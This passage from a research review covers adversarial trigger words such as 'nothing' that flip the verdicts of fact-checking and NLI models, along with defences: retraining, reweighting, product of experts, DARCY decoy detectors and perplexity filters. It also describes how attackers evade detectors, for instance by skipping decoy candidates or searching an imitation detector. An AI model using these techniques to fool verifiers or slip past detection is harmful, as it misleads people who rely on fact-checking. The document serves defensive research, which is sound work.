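| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on FEVER | 96 | 86 | 86 |

An unchanged answer after the first deletion is weak evidence, because another sentence in the document may still support the claim. That explanation is much less plausible after four deletions, and Llama's answer was still unchanged for about a quarter of the claims.

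The fine-tuned model's alarming result arose because Deng and colleagues trained it without any examples in which NEI was the right answer. Atanasova's RoBERTa verifier, which did train on NEI claims, usually returned NEI when the evidence belonged to a different claim.

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent verdicts to facts that the models memorised during training. For the fine-tuned model, giveaway phrases are an equally plausible explanation, since they also allow a correct answer without evidence. A model that relies on giveaway phrases should be easy to mislead with a word like "nothing", while one that has memorised that Cyprus attracts tourists may be harder to mislead. Adding trigger words to the claims after the deletions would help to distinguish the two causes.

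Deng and colleagues also trained Llama on claims with their evidence removed and NEI as the correct answer. This reduced the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the first deletion from 86 to 1 percent. Accuracy with all the evidence barely changed on FEVER, but on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, it was 74.9 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether the retrained model was harder to fool with an added word.

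## Retraining and detection experiments

If "nothing" flips verdicts because it signals REFUTES in the training claims, retraining a verifier on data without that signal should make the word harmless. Retraining is therefore both a defence and a test of the giveaway-phrase account. No published study appears to have retrained a FEVER verifier and then tried triggers on it, so the evidence comes from trigger experiments in NLI and from other tests of FEVER verifiers.

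### Adding triggers to the training data

The simplest defence is to put triggers in front of some training examples, keep the original labels and train the model a little longer. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) introduced this kind of retraining to find out why a model fails a difficult test set. The researcher trains the model on a few examples like those in the difficult set, then measures its accuracy on that set and on the original one. If the gap between the two accuracies closes, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the model still fails the difficult set, it has a weakness that more examples can't fix. If accuracy drops on the original test set, the two sets conflict, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions.

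Verma and Agarwal inoculated ELECTRA, their SNLI model, with 6,000 training examples. They put triggers in front of the hypothesis in 3,000 of them, left the other 3,000 unchanged and trained for one epoch. With their batch size of 256, that is only about 24 updates to the model. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, before retraining | 90.23 | 86.70 | 91.06 |
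| Triggers, before retraining | 25.78 | 25.76 | 83.63 |
| No trigger, after retraining | 88.92 | 84.81 | 91.16 |
| Triggers, after retraining | 90.13 | 87.53 | 91.96 |

The damage from the triggers disappeared, and performance on ordinary examples fell by less than two points. This suggests that the weakness came from SNLI's training data rather than ELECTRA's architecture, as the giveaway account predicts.

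The retraining result is much weaker evidence that ELECTRA now reasons better. The training and test examples contained triggers from the same search, so the model may have learned to disregard those words. One altered hypothesis, "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside", kept the label entailment. A model trained on many such examples may also disregard "nobody" where it really is a negation.

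The retrained model also did better with triggers than without them in all three classes, which is odd because a model that ignored the triggers should do equally well either way. The differences are 0.8 to 2.7 points, so they could be due to chance. But Verma and Agarwal had found separate triggers for each class, and if "nobody" appeared mostly with entailment examples in the new data, the model may have learned to associate it with entailment. The researchers describe the triggers as uniformly distributed in the new data, which would rule this out if they mean each word appeared equally often with each label. A model that had fully learned such a shortcut would also have scored close to 100 percent.

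Other tests could distinguish between the things that ELECTRA may have learned:

| Test after retraining | Ignores the trained words | Ignores any odd first word | Compares the two texts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained triggers at the front | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| New triggers at the front | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New triggers in the middle | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| "There is nobody at the stall", when the premise has a woman shopping there | Fails | Passes | Passes |

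Verma and Agarwal ran only the test in the first row. They already had a set of random words but didn't use it to test the model again after retraining. A stricter test would run a new gradient search on the retrained model, because a determined attacker would do the same.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* also reports that fine-tuning on adversarial samples improved a sentiment classifier. But this kind of retraining, called inoculation, can also make a model less accurate on ordinary examples. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 altered examples to retrain RoBERTa models that judge statements about tables. The models improved on the harder altered examples but got worse on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) recounts a related worry that inoculation had overfitted a question-answering model to peculiarities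 of the difficult test set.

### Inoculating a FEVER verifier

Thorne and Vlachos inoculated FEVER verifiers with about 700 of the symmetric pairs, in which the same claim appears with both supporting and refuting evidence. They tested the verifiers on other symmetric pairs and on ordinary FEVER claims. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
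|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| FEVER and pairs mixed together | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| FEVER first, then pairs | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| FEVER first, then pairs with EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, limits how much the model forgets. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new examples:

$$J(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

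Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter after training on FEVER, θᵢ is its new value, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the model's FEVER predictions depend on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is therefore larger for changes to important parameters. With BERT, EWC recovered 3.4 of the 8 points lost on FEVER but lost 2 points on the symmetric pairs.

The symmetric pairs don't include NEI, and Thorne and Vlachos blame this for the losses on FEVER. The omission may also have inflated the gains, because a verifier that predicts NEI less often will make fewer mistakes on a test where NEI is never correct, even if it compares claims and evidence no better than before.

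Mixing the pairs into the FEVER data avoids most of this problem because the training data still includes NEI claims. For RoBERTa, mixing achieved more than two thirds of the gain without lowering performance on FEVER. That makes mixing more attractive for the kind of verifier that Atanasova and colleagues attacked, although the gain varied more between training runs.

A high score after inoculation can be misleading. In an NLI experiment, Thorne and Vlachos retrained an ESIM model on antonym examples that were all labelled "contradiction". The model became almost perfect on new antonym examples because it had learned to answer "contradiction" every time, and its accuracy on the original NLI data fell to just above chance.

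### Reweighting the training claims

Schuster and colleagues tried to break the link between phrases and verdicts without writing new examples. They gave each training claim an extra weight αᵢ, which is never negative, and measured the bias of a phrase *wⱼ* towards a verdict *c* as

$$b_j^c=\frac{\sum_i I[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,I[y_i=c]}{\sum_i I[w_j\in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

The indicator *I* is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, *xᵢ* is the claim and *yᵢ* is its correct verdict. The formula gives the weighted share of claims containing the phrase that have the verdict *c*. They chose the weights by solving

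$$\min_{\alpha}\left(\sum_j\max_c b_j^c+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\right)$$

The first term is lowest when every phrase is spread evenly over the three verdicts, and the second term keeps the weights small. Training multiplies the loss on each claim by 1 + αᵢ.

Before reweighting, 83 percent of the claims containing "did not" were refuted. Afterwards the weighted share was 35 percent, close to the one third expected for an uninformative phrase. This requires the other claims with "did not" to have about nine times the weight of the refuted ones on average. For "yet to", which fell from 90 to 33 percent, the ratio is about 18. The association the verifier learns between "yet to" and a verdict therefore depends heavily on a small number of claims.

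Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on the newly written symmetric pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 percent and lowered its accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted claims from 86.2 to 84.6 percent. ESIM gained about as much on the pairs, from 55.9 to 59.3 percent, but lost more on FEVER, from 80.8 to 76.0 percent.

The gain is surprisingly small for a method that removed nearly all of the measured correlation. BERT had been 28 points worse on the pairs than on FEVER, and reweighting recovered only 3.3 of those points. The invented evidence in many pairs may explain part of the gap. The model may also have learned the correlation even though it was gone from the weighted data, since a large network can memorise a few heavily weighted exceptions and still use "did not" as a shortcut everywhere else.

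### Training against a claim-only classifier

Reweighting depends on a list of phrases. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) instead trained a claim-only classifier alongside the verifier to identify claims whose wording gives away the verdict. After training, they discarded the classifier and used the verifier alone.

Their first method, product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each verdict and rescales the results to add up to one:

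$$p_C(k)=\frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_l p_B(l)\,p_M(l)}$$

Here *p_B* comes from the claim-only classifier and *p_M* from the verifier. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss of the combined prediction *p_C*. Suppose the claim-only classifier gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 and each other verdict 0.05, while the verifier gives all three the same probability. The combined probability of REFUTES is then 0.90. If REFUTES is correct, the loss is 0.11, so training changes the verifier little. If SUPPORTS is correct, the loss is 3.00, and training strongly pushes the verifier to use evidence that outweighs the claim's wording. In ordinary training, the loss would be 1.10 in both cases.

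Debiased focal loss, their second method, uses the claim-only classifier to decide how much each example counts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-p_B(y_i)\right)^{\gamma}\log p_M(y_i)$$

The printed version lacks the minus sign. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2. In the same example, the claim gets a weight of 0.01 if REFUTES is correct and 0.90 if SUPPORTS is correct.

They compared these methods on BERT, with accuracies in percent:

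| Training method | FEVER development claims | Symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.99 | 56.49 |
| Reweighting | 84.6 | 61.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 |
| Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 |

Product of experts gained 9.8 points on the pairs and lost none on FEVER. Debiased focal loss gained 7.5 points on the pairs but lost about 3 on FEVER. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list a gain of 5.1 points for reweighting, but the table's reweighting figures come from Schuster and colleagues, whose BERT model started at 58.3 percent, so the gain is 3.3 points.

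These results support the giveaway account better than the reweighting results did, because a verifier that learns less from wording does better where wording is useless. But removing one shortcut can leave others in place. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, to test NLI models trained with either method. Training against clues in the hypothesis lowered BERT's accuracy on HANS by more than a percentage point.

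Neither team tested its verifiers on triggers, and the gains may not carry over to them. The giveaway phrases in symmetric pairs appear in normal sentences, while a trigger usually makes the claim ungrammatical. These methods also address only patterns in the training claims. If "nothing" is rare in those claims and affects the verifier because pretraining gave it a representation similar to those of other negations, training against a claim-only classifier may not help much.

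It would therefore be useful to add "nothing" to claims and compare how an ordinary verifier and one trained by product of experts respond. If the word lost its effect on NEI claims in the second verifier, that would directly support the giveaway account on FEVER, because a negation shouldn't change the verdict on those claims.

A later method, CLEVER, makes the correction when the verifier is in use. According to Liu and colleagues, it subtracts the output of a claim-only model from that of a model that reads both the claim and the evidence. This seems well suited to triggers, since the effect of a word that pushes both models towards REFUTES would partly cancel out. CLEVER raised BERT's accuracy by about 10 points on supported and refuted claims from earlier attacks, such as the rule-based rewrites, but those attacks didn't include triggers.

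### Planting decoy triggers

Detection is meant to recognise attacked texts without fixing the weakness they exploit. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, do this with decoys, which they call trapdoors. To protect the positive label of a sentiment classifier, for example, they add the phrase "queen gambit" to some negative reviews, label those reviews positive and include them in the training data. This makes the phrase a strong trigger, so an attacker who runs a gradient search on the classifier should find the decoy, or a word close to it, instead of a natural weakness.

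A second, smaller classifier takes the output of the main model's last layer and estimates whether the text contains a trigger. Searching for the words "queen gambit" wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may find a neighbouring word that has a similar effect.

DARCY chooses decoy words that move texts far from the other classes in the model's internal space. It keeps decoys for the same label close together and decoys for different labels apart, so the decoys interfere less with ordinary predictions.

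Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets of movie reviews, subjective versus objective sentences, and news topics, none of which involves checking a claim against evidence. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the datasets, with five decoys per label. The "evasive" attacker skips the 20 best candidates at each step of the search to avoid the decoys.

| Model | Triggers detected, ordinary attacker | False positives, ordinary attacker | Triggers detected, evasive attacker | False positives, evasive attacker |
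|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 96.0–100% | 0.8–6.8% | 87.6–99.8% | 2.4–9.3% |
| CNN | 99.3–100% | 1.1–11.0% | 71.5–99.9% | 3.2–14.7% |
| BERT | 95.4–100% | 0.1–6.2% | 85.3–100% | 0.1–6.2% |

These detection rates are impressive, but false positives can greatly outnumber detections when attacks are rare. Le and colleagues describe the false-positive rate against an ordinary attacker as below 1 percent on average, but the average in their table is about 3 percent with five decoys. Suppose one claim in 1,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 99 percent of these claims with a false-positive rate of 3 percent. Among 100,000 claims, it would catch 99 attacks and raise about 3,000 false alarms. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the claim to a second model, but not if it blocks the claim.

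The number of decoys also affects how well DARCY detects attacks. An attacker who knows that decoys exist can build an imitation of the detector and search for triggers that the imitation misses. This reduced detection almost to zero when DARCY used one decoy per label, but with ten or more, it still caught over 98 percent of attacks. DARCY was much less effective against an attacker with access to the real detector, regardless of the number of decoys. A 2024 paper reports universal triggers that DARCY misses.

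DARCY uses decoy triggers to catch attackers who search the protected model or a close copy of it. The larger problem for FEVER is that attackers do not need to search either one. They can take the trigger word "nothing" from a published list or search a separate verifier trained on the public FEVER claims, and neither approach leads to the decoys.

DARCY provides some of the best causal evidence for the giveaway account. Le and colleagues deliberately added a correlation between a phrase and a label, and gradient searches then converged on it so reliably that the detector caught nearly all the triggers they produced. So a correlation in the training data is enough to create a universal trigger, at least in these classification tasks. The experiment can't show that the natural triggers on FEVER arose in the same way.

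### Filtering by perplexity

A method that takes less computation is to reject claims to which a language model assigns low probability. The figures from Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this would probably work poorly. On FEVER, average perplexity was 11.92 for the original claims and 12.96 for the claims with triggers, a rise of only about 2 percent of the standard deviation, which is roughly 50. In three of the six directions, including both that start from refuted claims, the claims with triggers had a lower average perplexity than the originals.

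These averages don't completely rule out a useful filter. Standard deviations several times larger than the mean suggest that a few claims have very large scores, which can hide a consistent change in the rest. Judging a filter would require knowing what share of triggered claims a given cutoff catches and how many ordinary claims it rejects.

The small rise is also surprising. If a ten-token claim has a perplexity of 12, adding a word to which the language model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 would raise the perplexity to about 22, assuming the other tokens keep their probabilities. Either most of the triggers were fairly predictable to RoBERTa, or its scores were insensitive to one odd word, in which case another language model might work better.

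Words like "only" would still be hard to filter, because "Only Romani have moved to the Americas" is normal English. The claims that GPT-2 wrote around the triggers were also mostly fluent. For other classification tasks, Song and colleagues designed triggers to read more naturally and found that automatic measures were worse at identifying them.

Le and colleagues tested two other general-purpose filters on BERT. They scored each by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the filter ranks a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.50 is chance. The first filter removes the first few words of a text and measures how much its meaning changes. It scored between 0.50 and 0.63. The second treats uncertain predictions as suspicious. It scored only 0.21 to 0.38 because BERT was usually more certain about attacked texts than clean ones, which is what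 one would expect if a trigger acts as strong evidence for a label.

### Which attacks have a defence

In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues count 53 attacks on fact-checking systems and find defences against 13 of them. These defences cover 10 of 38 attacks on claims, 2 of 13 attacks on evidence and 1 of 2 attacks that create new claim-evidence pairs. The survey includes the FEVER triggers of Atanasova and colleagues but lists no defence against them.

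Three of the 13 attacks are counted because of CLEVER, even though, according to the survey, it does not tackle them directly. But the survey also leaves out NLI and general text classification, so it doesn't cover DARCY or the retraining of ELECTRA.

Much of the work on defences has focused on the symmetric pairs. Eight of the methods in the survey address them, including reweighting, product of experts and debiased focal loss. These methods target the same correlations that probably make "nothing" an effective trigger, so they are the obvious defences to try first against triggers on FEVER.
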